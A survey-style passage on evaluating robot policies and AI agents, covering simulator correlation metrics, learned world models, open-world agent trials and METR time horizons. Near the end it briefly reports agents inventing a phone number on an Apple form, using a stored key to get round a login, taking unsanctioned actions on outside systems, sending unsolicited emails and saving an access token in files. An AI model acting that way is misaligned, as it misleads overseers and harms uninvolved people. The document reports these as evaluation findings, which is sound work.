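The real scores differ from their average by 30, 10, 0 and −40 points, and X's scores differ from their own average by 20, 0, 5 and −25. Multiplying these in pairs and adding gives 600 + 0 + 0 + 1,000 = 1,600. The squared differences add up to 2,600 for the real scores and 1,050 for X, so *r* = 1,600 / √(2,600 × 1,050) ≈ 0.97. For Y, the products add up to 650, and *r* ≈ 0.39.

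Simulator X reverses B and C, whose real scores differ by 10 points, so its MMRV is (0 + 10 + 10 + 0) / 4 = 5 points, or 0.05. Simulator Y reverses C and D, which are 40 points apart, so its MMRV is (0 + 0 + 40 + 40) / 4 = 20 points, or 0.20. Y's mistake is much worse, but the Spearman correlation is 0.8 for both simulators because it compares only the rankings, and each simulator reverses one pair of neighbours.

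Simulated success rates can correlate highly with real ones and still be inaccurate. X's scores average 30%, while the real ones average 50%. The correlation also depends on which policies the evaluator includes. Without the weak policy D, X's correlation falls from 0.97 to 0.84.

In SIMPLER, six policies on tasks with a Google robot gave an average *r* of 0.92 and an MMRV of 0.056. Three of the six were the same policy at different stages of training, including one that had barely begun to learn. Such large differences in skill make a high correlation easier to achieve. Still, SIMPLER did far better than the common shortcut of measuring how closely a policy's movements match recorded demonstrations, which gave an *r* of only 0.31.

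### Results with newer policies

*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that SIMPLER works less well for more recent policies. SIMPLER pastes a photograph of the real scene behind the simulated robot, which doesn't work when the camera moves with the robot's wrist, as it does for most newer general-purpose policies. Jain and colleagues instead reconstruct the scene from a two-to-five-minute video and load its shapes into a physics engine. They report an average *r* of 0.9 after briefly training the policies on simulated data.

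*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) made a larger comparison, testing existing simulators instead of presenting a new one. It ran five policies on nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 attempts in three simulators and 1,115 on real robots. The researchers changed the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the object to be handled. The table gives averages over these changes.

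| Simulator | Physics engine | Spearman | Pearson | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | Isaac Sim | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | MuJoCo | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER (no new objects) | SAPIEN | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.128 |

The averages hide large differences between types of change. VLA-Arena's ranking of the policies matched the ranking on real robots exactly when the wording changed, but had no correlation with it when the appearance changed. The simulators also differed in which changes reduced performance most. On real robots it was unfamiliar objects, and REALM reproduced this. In VLA-Arena it was by far changes of layout, so a developer who relied on it might work on the wrong weakness.

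The real-world results are uncertain too. Each policy had about 45 real attempts for each kind of change. For a policy that succeeded half the time, the standard error would be about 7 percentage points, which is larger than REALM's average rank violation of 3 points. The comparison is good evidence that SIMPLER poorly predicts how these newer policies perform in the real world, but weaker evidence that REALM predicts this better than VLA-Arena.

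Training the policies briefly on simulated examples raised REALM's Pearson correlation from 0.79 to 0.88. Some training of this kind may be necessary, because in *MESA* (2026) policies trained only on real data scored too low in the simulator to be ranked. But a policy with extra training is not quite the one that will run on the real robot, and according to the larger comparison, too much of this training can hide how well a policy copes with new conditions.

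Other recent figures are hard to compare. *RoboLab* ranked four policies in the same order as RoboArena, where people compare policies on real robots without knowing which is which. A random ranking would match 1 time in 24. *X2Real* reports a correlation of 0.84, but for a single model trained on real data. That figure seems to measure how well the simulator predicts which tasks the model will do worse on, not which of several models is best. *AnyRank* (2026) concludes that existing simulators, including neural ones that generate video, predict real performance only weakly when starting conditions vary widely.

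Evaluators can run fewer real trials by using an imperfect simulator if they measure its error. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines many simulated trials with a small set run both in simulation and on the real robot. Suppose a policy succeeds with 70% of 1,000 simulated objects. On 50 objects tested both ways, it succeeds with 68% in simulation and 58% in reality. The simulator overstates success by 10 points on those objects, so the corrected estimate is 60%. In one experiment, the method needed over 25% fewer real trials than testing only on the robot. The reduction depends on how well simulated and real results match object by object, and adding more simulated trials eventually stops helping.

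## Learned world models as test environments

A *learned world model* is a neural network that has learned from recordings to predict what a robot's cameras will show after a given action. A physics engine can simulate only objects whose shapes, weights and surfaces someone has described to it, but an evaluator can create a new test scene for a learned world model with little more than photographs of the scene. Because the network generates only pictures and keeps no separate record of where each object is, objects can change or disappear from one picture to the next, and the grader has to judge success from the video.

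### One test in a generated world

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that could test a robot's control policy on a task, such as putting a mug on a plate, without moving a robot. It starts with images from two fixed cameras and one on the robot's wrist. The policy receives these images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions, and returns a short series of movements. Ordinary software calculates where these movements would take the arm. The world model then generates the next images from that result and the earlier images.

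The policy then chooses its next movements based on the generated images. If the gripper has stopped two centimetres short of the mug, the policy can detect the gap and move closer. This cycle repeats until there are 30 seconds of video.

Afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-4o receives one frame per second and scores the attempt from 0 to 5. The robot gets 5 for completing the task, 2 for approaching the mug without touching it and 0 for irrelevant movements. The scale also allows for faults in the generated world. If the mug falls apart as soon as the gripper touches it, the attempt gets 3, because the policy had at least reached the right object. GPT-4o uses the fixed cameras to judge whether the task succeeded and the wrist camera only to detect faults, which are more common in the wrist camera's fast-moving images.

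This scale doesn't penalize the policy for the world model's mistakes, but it can't show how the policy would have performed without them. If one policy holds mugs firmly and another drops half of them, both score 3 when the generated mug falls apart on contact.

### Reacting to images or replaying movements

RoboWorld runs a *closed loop*, in which the policy's movements change the images, which then change its next movements. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead tested their world model, HF-WM, by replay. They gave it the first image of a real trial and the movements the policy had made in that trial, and it generated the rest of the video. The policy never saw the generated images, so if a generated mug stood two centimetres too far to the left, the arm would still reach for the real mug's position.

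Replaying the movements from a real robot trial in a world model is a good way to check the model, because the same movements from the same start should produce nearly the same video. But replay can't reduce the number of real trials needed to evaluate a new policy. The policy has to control a real robot before there are movements to replay, and by then evaluators already know whether it succeeded.

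The recorded movements may reveal the result to the judge. A robot that has missed the mug might reach for it again, and the judge could take the second attempt as a sign of failure even if the world model got the mug's motion wrong. A closed loop, in which the policy responds to the generated images, is a harder test for the world model because one wrong image can lead the policy to make a movement it would never make in reality, which takes the next prediction further from the real trial.

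*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of video world models, also distinguishes models that predict the results of given actions from those that interact with an agent in a closed loop. Accurate predictions from given actions don't establish that a model can interact with an agent in this way.

### Comparisons with real robots and with simulators

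Jeon and colleagues tested eight publicly available policies from RoboArena's real-robot leaderboard. They generated 4,186 attempts, each beginning with the opening images of a real RoboArena trial. The policies' average scores correlated with their RoboArena scores at *r* = 0.989. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-4o as the judge, the correlation was 0.944. The comparison took about 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor, and nobody had to reset a table between attempts.

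Tu and colleagues used six RoboArena policies, with the same 90 sessions for each, and had GPT-5 judge the 540 generated videos. The predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones and differed from them by 2.41 percentage points on average, or about two sessions in 90. These figures don't show how often the verdict on an individual session was right, because opposite errors cancel out in a success rate. If the world model had turned ten real failures into successes and ten real successes into failures, the predicted rate would still have been exactly right.

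A world model can also specialise in a single task. For *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) recorded about 600 short episodes for each task, which took one person around six hours. They tested four types of policy, both in a closed loop with the world model and on real robots, on four tasks that included threading a rope through clips and sweeping up a pile of pieces. The scores correlated strongly on all four tasks, but the world model's were slightly too high on three.

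The conditions favoured the world model. Each task had only 20 starting positions, all of the kind the world model had been trained on. As with SIMPLER, the comparison also included partly trained versions of the policies, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team also tested unfamiliar scenes. For *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), it adapted the company's video generator, Veo, to respond to robot movements, and edited the starting images to add new objects and backgrounds. The team ran more than 1,600 real-world trials with eight versions of a policy on five tasks, and reported that the simulator had predicted which versions would do better. Outsiders can't easily repeat this work because systems of this kind are often closed-source, as Wang and colleagues point out.

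Other studies compared the world model only with another simulator. *RoboScape* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a strong correlation between its world model's results and a simulator's. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) compares success rates in an early version of the system later called WorldGym with those in LIBERO, a conventional robot simulator. Agreement with a simulator shows that the world model has learned to imitate it, but a perfect imitation would also reproduce the simulator's errors, such as incorrect friction.

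### How much six policies can establish

A correlation of 0.983 sounds almost perfect, but it describes only six policies. Fisher's method estimates how far it might be from the correlation that a much larger set of similar policies would give. The method first converts the correlation *r* into a quantity whose error is easier to calculate:

*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)].

With *n* policies, the standard error of *z* is about 1/√(*n* − 3). For HF-WM, *z* ≈ 2.38 and the standard error is 1/√3 ≈ 0.58. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 1.25 to 3.51. Converting these two values back into correlations gives 0.85 and 0.998.

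| Measure | Policies | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| HF-WM, success rate | 6 | 0.983 | 0.85 to 0.998 |
| RoboWorld, score from 0 to 5 | 8 | 0.989 | 0.94 to 0.998 |
| RoboWorld, success rate | 8 | 0.901 | 0.54 to 0.98 |

The results show that HF-WM's predictions are related to reality, but not that HF-WM is better than a good physics-engine simulator. For example, the 0.88 that REALM reached lies inside HF-WM's interval.

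More sessions per policy would make each measured success rate more precise but would not make the six policies more representative of other policies. Tu and colleagues would have needed 15 policies to halve the standard error of *z*.

The calculation also assumes that the policies are a random sample of those that developers will want to test. Both studies took their policies from RoboArena, and both world models were trained partly on DROID, a collection of recordings made with the same kind of robot setup. The studies also shared at least one policy, so they are not fully independent. A policy that controls a different robot or produces unusual movements could fall well outside these intervals.

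### The right order with the wrong success rate

If a judge adds one point to every policy's average score, the correlation stays the same. Jeon and colleagues found a similar shift when they compared GPT-4o with human graders on about 100 generated attempts. GPT-4o's scores averaged about one point higher on the six-level scale, and it sometimes rated a task complete or nearly complete when almost nothing in the scene had changed.

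This may not matter to a developer choosing between two policies, but one deciding whether a robot is reliable enough for a hospital needs to know the actual success rate. The results from Quevedo and colleagues show how far the estimate can be from that rate. They tested OpenVLA, a policy whose attempts had supplied part of the world model's training data, and three worse versions they made by adding random noise to its movements. The first row below averages their results for four groups of tasks.

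| Policy | Success rate in LIBERO | Estimate from the world model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| With slight noise | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| With more noise | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| With heavy noise | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The world model underrated the familiar policy and overrated all three noisy ones. Quevedo and colleagues emphasise that it ranked the three noisy versions correctly. But it ranked the slightly noisy version above the original, which actually succeeded about seven times as often. The estimate of 0.50 has a standard error of 0.15, so the reversal could be due to chance, but chance can't plausibly explain why such a large difference disappeared.

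Correcting the estimates with a small set of paired trials would have worked only if each policy had its own set. A correction based on the original policy would have raised every estimate and increased the errors for the noisy versions.

### Why generated worlds make tasks too easy

People usually record robots to teach them tasks, so most recordings show a robot succeeding. A world model's training data therefore includes many examples of a gripper closing around a mug and lifting it, but few of a gripper closing beside the mug and rising without it. When a noisy policy misses by two centimetres, the model may still predict that the mug rises, because that is the most familiar outcome. Quevedo and colleagues likewise conclude that their model is more likely to wrongly predict success when the movements are unfamiliar.

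Written instructions can add to the problem. Tu and colleagues found that when a world model received a description of the task, its video could follow the description instead of the robot's movements. They therefore gave HF-WM the same general sentence for every robot video. RoboWorld's world model receives no text, so the instruction can't influence its predictions.

Tu and colleagues also tried to train HF-WM to simulate failures without recordings of failures. They altered successful movements, for example by opening the gripper too early or shifting the arm to one side. The model generated four possible videos for each altered movement and received a reward for videos that matched the movement and looked physically plausible. In the model's videos, a cup released by the gripper stayed in the air before this training and fell after it.

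Both parts of the reward were necessary. When the team rewarded only plausibility, the model tended to produce almost motionless scenes, which break no physical laws but don't follow the robot's movement. When it rewarded only agreement with the movement, objects behaved implausibly. An AI model judged plausibility by answering a list of questions about each video, so HF-WM learned to produce what that model rated as plausible, which is not always how real objects behave.

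### Objects that change and errors that grow

Even a world model with no bias towards success is less accurate when the robot touches something. Jeon and colleagues report that their generated scenes were usually stable before contact, but objects could disintegrate or change shape afterwards. In videos from Quevedo and colleagues, the arm generally moved correctly, but an orange disappeared and another object turned into something else. They suggest this is because the training videos contain many more frames of arms moving than of arms handling objects.

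Small errors also grow because each generated image helps determine the next one. If a mug drifts by half a millimetre per frame in the same direction, at 15 frames per second, it will have moved 22.5 centimetres after 30 seconds without anything touching it. Wang and colleagues found drifting robot arms and missing details when they ran other world models for about 19 seconds. Their own model ran stably for more than ten minutes, but each version simulated only one task in a familiar setting.

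This happens partly because the network usually predicts the next image from real ones during training, but has to continue from its own imperfect images during a test. Developers can train it on its own images instead, but if it still has to reproduce the recording, it can learn incorrect physics. For example, a generated image might show the mug too far to the left, while the recording shows the gripper closing on the real mug and lifting it. The network then learns that a gripper can lift a mug by closing beside it.

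Jeon and colleagues compromise by mixing the network's own slightly wrong images with images based on the recordings. They tested this on short clips of a robot pushing objects, measuring how different the network's images looked from the real video. With one conventional training method, the difference rose from 0.055 in the first half of the clip to 0.106 in the second. With the mixed method, it rose less than half as much, from 0.053 to 0.077.

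### Measuring physical accuracy

Most measurements of world models compare generated images with real ones, which is weak evidence of whether a generated world is useful for testing. Quevedo and colleagues had people decide whether 128 generated videos matched the real ones. Three common measures of image similarity correlated with these judgments at only about 0.4. An image can score well on such measures because its large background matches almost perfectly, even if the one object that matters has disappeared.

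Shang and colleagues also measured how strongly the generated video depended on the robot's actions. Their model, RoboScape, scored 3.34, while two earlier ones, iVideoGPT and IRASim, scored 0.11 and 0.03. A model with a score near zero generates much the same video whatever the robot does, so researchers can't use it to tell a good policy from a bad one. RoboScape was the most accurate of five models at representing distance from the camera, but its average error was still 36% of the true distance.

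More recent models follow actions better. Tu and colleagues trained a second network to infer the robot's movements from a video, then measured how far the inferred movements were from those the world model had received. Lower numbers are better:

| World model | Error on successful attempts | Error on failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 1.191 | 1.344 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.887 | 1.011 |
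| OSCAR | 0.445 | 0.712 |
| HF-WM before failure training | 0.334 | 0.376 |
| HF-WM after failure training | 0.328 | 0.336 |

The figures fit the explanation that world models handle failures badly because their training data contains few of them. But the successful attempts came from DROID and the failed ones from a separate collection of robot recordings, so some of the difference may be due to unfamiliar scenes. HF-WM was also much better than the others before it was trained on failures. It had been trained on 83,000 recordings of people handling objects as well as about 45,000 of robots, and adding the human recordings improved its results on every measure.

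This test checks the motion of the arm, which world models already represent fairly well, but not whether a cup slides the right distance after a push or whether a full jug is harder to lift than an empty one. A physics engine can also get these things wrong, but an engineer can find the friction coefficient and change it. A video model has no such setting, so correcting it usually means collecting more recordings and retraining it.

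### Rare and dangerous situations

Generated worlds are most attractive where real tests would be dangerous. Jeon and colleagues used an image editor to turn photographs of ordinary robot scenes into eight unusual places, including a nuclear facility, a mine tunnel and the inside of a spacecraft. They removed unsuitable images by hand, which left 746 starting scenes. The robot policies' scores in these scenes correlated at 0.970 with their scores on the ordinary RoboArena leaderboard.

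The researchers see this as a sign that the method could test policies before anyone sends a robot to such places. But no robot worked in a real mine or spacecraft for the comparison, so the correlation shows only that the new surroundings hardly changed the ranking. The policies may really be equally good in both settings, or the world model may have kept applying what it had learned from ordinary rooms. For example, a released cup should float in an orbiting spacecraft, but cups only fall in the model's training data.

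The same problem arises with video models of driving, such as GAIA-1. A car braking from 50 kilometres per hour stops after about 14 metres if the friction coefficient is 0.7, which is typical of a dry road. On ice, with a coefficient of 0.1, it needs about 98 metres. A model trained mainly on dry roads could generate a convincing icy street and still show the car stopping after 14 metres. A driving policy that brakes far too late for ice would then pass the test.

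False alarms also matter when the event is rare. Suppose a policy would cause one accident in 10,000 real drives, while the world model's mistakes, such as a pedestrian who appears from nowhere, cause one in 1,000 simulated drives. Then 10,000 simulated drives would produce about 11 accidents, only one of them caused by the policy. Engineers could study all 11 and try to reproduce them on a test track, but they couldn't use that count to estimate the policy's real accident rate.

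Accidents are rarely recorded, which makes simulating them useful but also makes validation weakest there. A model has few recordings to learn from, and there are few real cases with which to compare its predictions. Wu and colleagues list rare events among the open problems for video world models. For now, generated worlds can suggest dangers worth investigating, but the absence of accidents in one is poor evidence that a policy is safe.

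### Generated worlds for other agents

World models can also test agents that have no physical body. Genie, from Google DeepMind, learned to generate interactive worlds from videos that didn't record which controls were pressed. Its successor Genie 3 (2025) creates a world from a written description, and a person or an agent can move around in it for a few minutes. Google DeepMind had SIMA, its video game agent, pursue goals in these worlds.

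With a learned world model, an evaluator can describe a flooded warehouse or an unfamiliar island and have a new test within moments, so the agent can't have memorised the map as it could in a fixed game. But a conventional game has a record of every door and key, which a program can use to check whether the agent has reached its goal. In a generated world, a person or a model judge usually has to judge success from the video.

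Wu and colleagues distinguish between a video whose successive frames fit together and one that shows a consistent world. Suppose an agent sees a key in a drawer, closes the drawer and returns a minute later. The drawer may open smoothly but now contain a spoon. Each frame follows naturally from the one before, but the agent fails a memory test despite remembering the key correctly, because the contents of the drawer have changed.

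Comparing two agents is difficult too, because the network generates unseen parts of the world as an agent approaches them. Two agents that take different routes may face different obstacles, even if they started from the same description. Evaluators can reduce this problem by averaging results over many worlds. They can also use generated worlds to find unexpected weaknesses, then rebuild the situations that exposed them in an ordinary simulator, where every agent faces the same obstacles and a program can check the result.

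## Long tasks in the real world

Every simulation leaves something out, so some evaluators instead give an agent a long job in the real world. In these open-world evaluations, the evaluators may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability they are testing. The results can show that an agent is able to do a job, but they rarely show how often it would succeed.

### Publishing an app

Kapoor and colleagues run a series of open-world evaluations called CRUX. In the first, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Many benchmarks already test whether agents can write code, so the researchers were more interested in the paperwork of publishing an app. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in a harness called OpenClaw, and it had a Mac and accounts with Apple, Gmail and GitHub.

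In about 45 minutes, the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy on a web page, completed Apple's forms and submitted the app for review. It then kept checking for a reply until Apple approved the app ten days later.

The agent made two errors. First, while waiting, it could not find the Apple account login details the team had given it, and asked for help. A team member suggested reusing the earlier details, and the agent then found a stored key that let it continue without logging in. Second, it invented a phone number when Apple's form asked for one. The researchers discovered this only when they reviewed the logs. They had told the agent they would count its unnecessary requests for help, which may have encouraged it to make up a number instead of asking.

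The team stepped in five times altogether, but blamed the other four on Apple's rules or its own set-up. For example, Apple blocks simulated mouse clicks on some security messages, and OpenClaw crashed once. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that not counting the crash against the agent was a judgment call.

The run cost about $1,000, of which only $25 was for building and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest was spent checking on Apple's review, because the researchers had set the agent to wake every 5 minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual 30. Partway through, the agent, unprompted, cut its running cost from $35 to $3 an hour by handing the checks to helper agents and keeping shorter notes. The total is therefore a poor guide to what publishing another app this way would cost.

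Anyone can check whether an app is in the store, so this task has an unusually clear measure of success. But Apple's approval is weak evidence of quality, since the app has a sound switch that does nothing and its picture in the store has obvious formatting errors. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the experiment did not test how the agent would deal with a rejection.

### Building a compiler

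Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, which translates programs written in C into instructions that a processor can run. The work took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can compile the Linux operating system. The agents had no internet access, but Kapoor and colleagues still count this as an open-world evaluation because it was a single long project that people judged in detail.

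Agents wrote the compiler's code, while Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, spent most of his effort on the tests and other feedback that guided them. He argues that the tests have to be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem. When he noticed recurring mistakes, he designed new tests to catch them.

Carlini could also compare Claude's compiler with an established one, GCC. At one stage all 16 agents were stuck on the same fault when compiling Linux. He had GCC compile most of the files and Claude's compiler the rest. If the resulting system broke, the fault was in the files Claude's compiler had handled, and recompiling some of those with GCC narrowed it down further. The agents could then work on different faults in different files. Few long projects have a finished equivalent to check against, so the compiler is weaker evidence about projects that produce something new.

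The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most standard collections. But the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those GCC produces with all its optimisations switched off, and it still relied on GCC for one step in starting Linux on some processors. New features often broke old ones. Kapoor and colleagues note that users complained it could not compile "hello world", the traditional first program, without extra set-up.

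Observers disagreed about the project partly because its developers did not specify what it was measuring. It was impressive as a test of whether agents can work productively for two weeks, but much less so as a replacement for GCC. According to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026), Chris Lattner, who has built several well-known compilers, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Willison took from the review that design becomes more important when AI automates writing code.

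### Research papers that their examiners rejected

A research question has no reference product like GCC to compare an answer with. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Those researchers already knew the questions well, and they reviewed what the agents wrote. The agents could not look up the findings because the papers were unpublished.

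The usual alternative is to submit AI-written papers to a conference without telling the reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues consider this a weak test. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the accepted ones.

Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

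One paper posed the problem of detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The agent tried six approaches and abandoned them all within 14 hours. It then spent the remaining days writing a paper to argue that the model's internal signals could not provide such a detector. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since the failure of a few signals does not rule out the others.

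Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. An AI reviewer repeatedly told them their drafts were not good enough, but they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent wrote a paper worth accepting, so the reviewer was right to reject the drafts. This doesn't show that it can recognise good research, because a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts.

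The study has obvious weaknesses. It covers two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one task with a different model and harness, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and saw many of the same failures. That agent also budgeted poorly, but in a different way, using up its $3,000 in just over two days.

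| | App | Compiler | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $1,000 | Just under $20,000 | Up to $3,000 each, plus computing |
| Time | 10 days, mostly waiting | 2 weeks | 6 days each |
| Human help | Five interventions, one because of an agent error | Tests and feedback throughout | A software repair, a longer deadline and a request for clearer writing |
| Judge of the result | Apple, then people reading logs | Tests, then users and experts | Authors of the original papers |
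| Outcome | Published with small faults | Compiles Linux, but inefficiently | Both rejected |

### What one success can establish

The main argument for open-world evaluations is that they give early warning. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their experiment four weeks before publishing it, because spammers might soon use agents to submit thousands of apps. A single success was enough to justify the warning, because even if only one attempt in ten worked, a spammer spending $25 on each would pay about $250 per published app, apart from the cost of monitoring the reviews.

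These evaluations also include obstacles that benchmarks remove, such as waiting for a reviewer or proving who owns an account. An agent that fails a benchmark task because of a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs off a website, can look less capable than it is. In an open-world evaluation, a person can solve the puzzle and let the agent continue. This helps show what the agent could do under good conditions, but it also removes some of the realism the evaluators wanted, because an agent in ordinary use might have nobody to help it.

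The main objection is that one run is weak evidence of reliability. An agent that succeeds only 5% of the time can still succeed on its first attempt, so one success can't rule out a rate that low with much confidence. Selective reporting makes this worse. If an agent succeeds 10% of the time and its developer runs it ten times, the developer has a 65% chance of getting at least one success to announce (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65).

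Differences between runs can also be larger than differences between agents, so these tests can't rank agents reliably. No one can repeat the same test later either, because the internet changes and may by then contain descriptions of the first attempt.

Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators state what they are measuring, do practice runs, record every intervention, watch the agent as it works, publish its logs and report the cost. Published logs let outsiders check how an agent succeeded and how much help it had. They are less useful against selective reporting, since outsiders can't examine undisclosed runs. Kapoor and colleagues also suggest reporting success rates over repeated attempts where possible, which would address this problem if evaluators counted every attempt. However, few evaluators will make many attempts when each run costs $20,000.

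### Measuring tasks by how long people need

METR tries to measure progress on long tasks while keeping the repetition that open-world evaluations lack. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced its *time horizon* in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks on which the model should succeed half the time. The model usually finishes much faster than a person would, so a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily mean that it works for two hours.

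The researchers timed people on most of 170 tasks, mainly in software and machine learning, and ran each model about eight times on each task. A program scored the results. They then fitted a curve for each model. If *t* is the time a task takes people and *h* is the model's horizon, the predicted chance of success is

*p* = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ],

where *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* = *h*, the chance is 1/2. Suppose a model has a two-hour horizon and *β* is 0.86. The formula gives an 80% chance of success on a 24-minute task and a 20% chance on a ten-hour task. Kwa and colleagues similarly found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

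A model with a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length may solve some of them every time and others never. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

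OpenAI's o3 had the longest horizon in the original study, at about 110 minutes. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

The horizon also depends on which people METR times. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own programming jobs to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' results matched what the contractors' times would predict, not the maintainers'. One job took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor over an hour and a half, and the agents failed it in all 30 attempts. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to the work that a new employee or freelancer, rather than someone who knows the project, could do in two hours.

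### Whether messier tasks change the trend

Most of METR's tasks are tidier than real work because they are self-contained and a program can score them. To find out how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 *messiness* factors, such as whether resources are limited, whether the problem is new and whether the environment changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, especially when they received no clear feedback or had to look for information they hadn't been pointed to.

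But performance improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks, and the researchers found no sign that progress on the messier ones was levelling off. No model in the study, however, succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that this should have been METR's main result because those tasks are more like real work.

Both findings can be true. If messiness cut every model's horizon to a quarter, models would need two more doublings to reach any given length. At seven months per doubling, they would get there 14 months later, but progress would be just as fast. The current length of the horizon matters more for deciding whether to use an agent today, and its growth rate matters more for forecasting the next few years. Transformer's figure describes models from early 2025 or before, so it does not show how current models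 would do.

The ratings can't show how AI systems perform on the messiest real work, because even METR's messiest tasks had to be clear enough for a program to score. That requirement would exclude tasks such as calming an angry client or deciding which product to drop.

### Running out of long tasks

By 2026, the best models had become too capable for the test to measure well. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the enlarged collection take people 16 hours or longer.

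Short tasks can't make up for a shortage of long ones. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an online critique, points out that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the 82 tasks that take people less than four minutes. Those results provide almost no information about the task length at which the model's success rate falls to half. With only five tasks in the relevant range, a model that solves three has a success rate of 60%, and one different result would make it 40% or 80%. Running each task several more times helps only a little, because a model often solves the same task every time or never.

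Adding longer tasks is difficult because METR has to find out how long people take to complete them. People made 558 timed attempts at tasks in the two collections that contain the longer ones, and METR uses only the 286 that succeeded. If half the attempts at a 40-hour task failed, six experts would each have to work for a week to produce three usable times. The original study already relied on researchers' estimates for 21 tasks.

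Money is only part of the problem. Replies to the critique point out that few tasks longer than 16 hours are fully self-contained, since long projects usually depend on colleagues and earlier decisions. LawrenceC of METR writes that METR and Epoch AI built MirrorCode, a set of longer tasks in which agents recreate existing programs. These tasks turned out to be less like the rest of METR's collection, and models had partly saturated them before they were finished. Epoch AI estimates that one of the tasks Claude Opus 4.6 completed would take an engineer weeks, but this time has not been measured.

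### Trials with working developers

Even a perfect set of long tasks would show only what an agent can do by itself. A field trial measures whether people work faster with AI. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which tasks a developer may use AI for, then compare how long the two groups of tasks take. These times include writing instructions, waiting for the agent, and checking and correcting its work, which benchmark scores leave out.

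In a 2025 trial, METR found that AI models from early that year slowed down experienced open-source developers, at a time when it was measuring time horizons of up to nearly two hours. The two results are compatible. Suppose a job would take a contractor 90 minutes but takes the project's maintainer only 10. If the maintainer spends 5 minutes instructing an agent and 10 checking its work, she loses 5 minutes, even though the agent completed what counts as a 90-minute task.

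A follow-up study suggested that newer models do speed developers up considerably. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that this type of trial is now unreliable and that the true gain was probably larger than the data suggested. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to save them time.

This can hide much of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. With AI, five take 20 minutes and the other five still take an hour. The average falls from 60 minutes to 40, a saving of a third. If she keeps four of the faster tasks out of the trial to be sure she can use AI on them, the remaining six average about 53 minutes with AI, and the measured saving is only 11%.

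Many developers also run several agents at once, which makes the time for each task misleading. For example, a developer might take three hours to do three tasks one after another, but only 90 minutes to do them side by side. The trial would record 90 minutes for each task instead of an hour, a 50% increase, although the developer finished all three in half the time. Researchers could instead measure a developer's total output over several weeks, but they would then need a way to compare the value of different pieces of work.

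### The risk of real connections

An agent with access to the real world can also harm people who never agreed to take part in a test. In 2026, several AI developers disclosed that agents under evaluation had reached outside systems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%) in which agents had internet access. At that rate, ten independent runs would more likely than not include at least one such action, but the rate would depend heavily on the model, the task and the permissions.

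Milder problems have appeared in open-world evaluations too. In AI Village, a project that gives several agents their own computers and open-ended goals, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Kirgis and colleagues found that in one of the research runs, the agent had saved an access token, which works much like a password, in the project's files.

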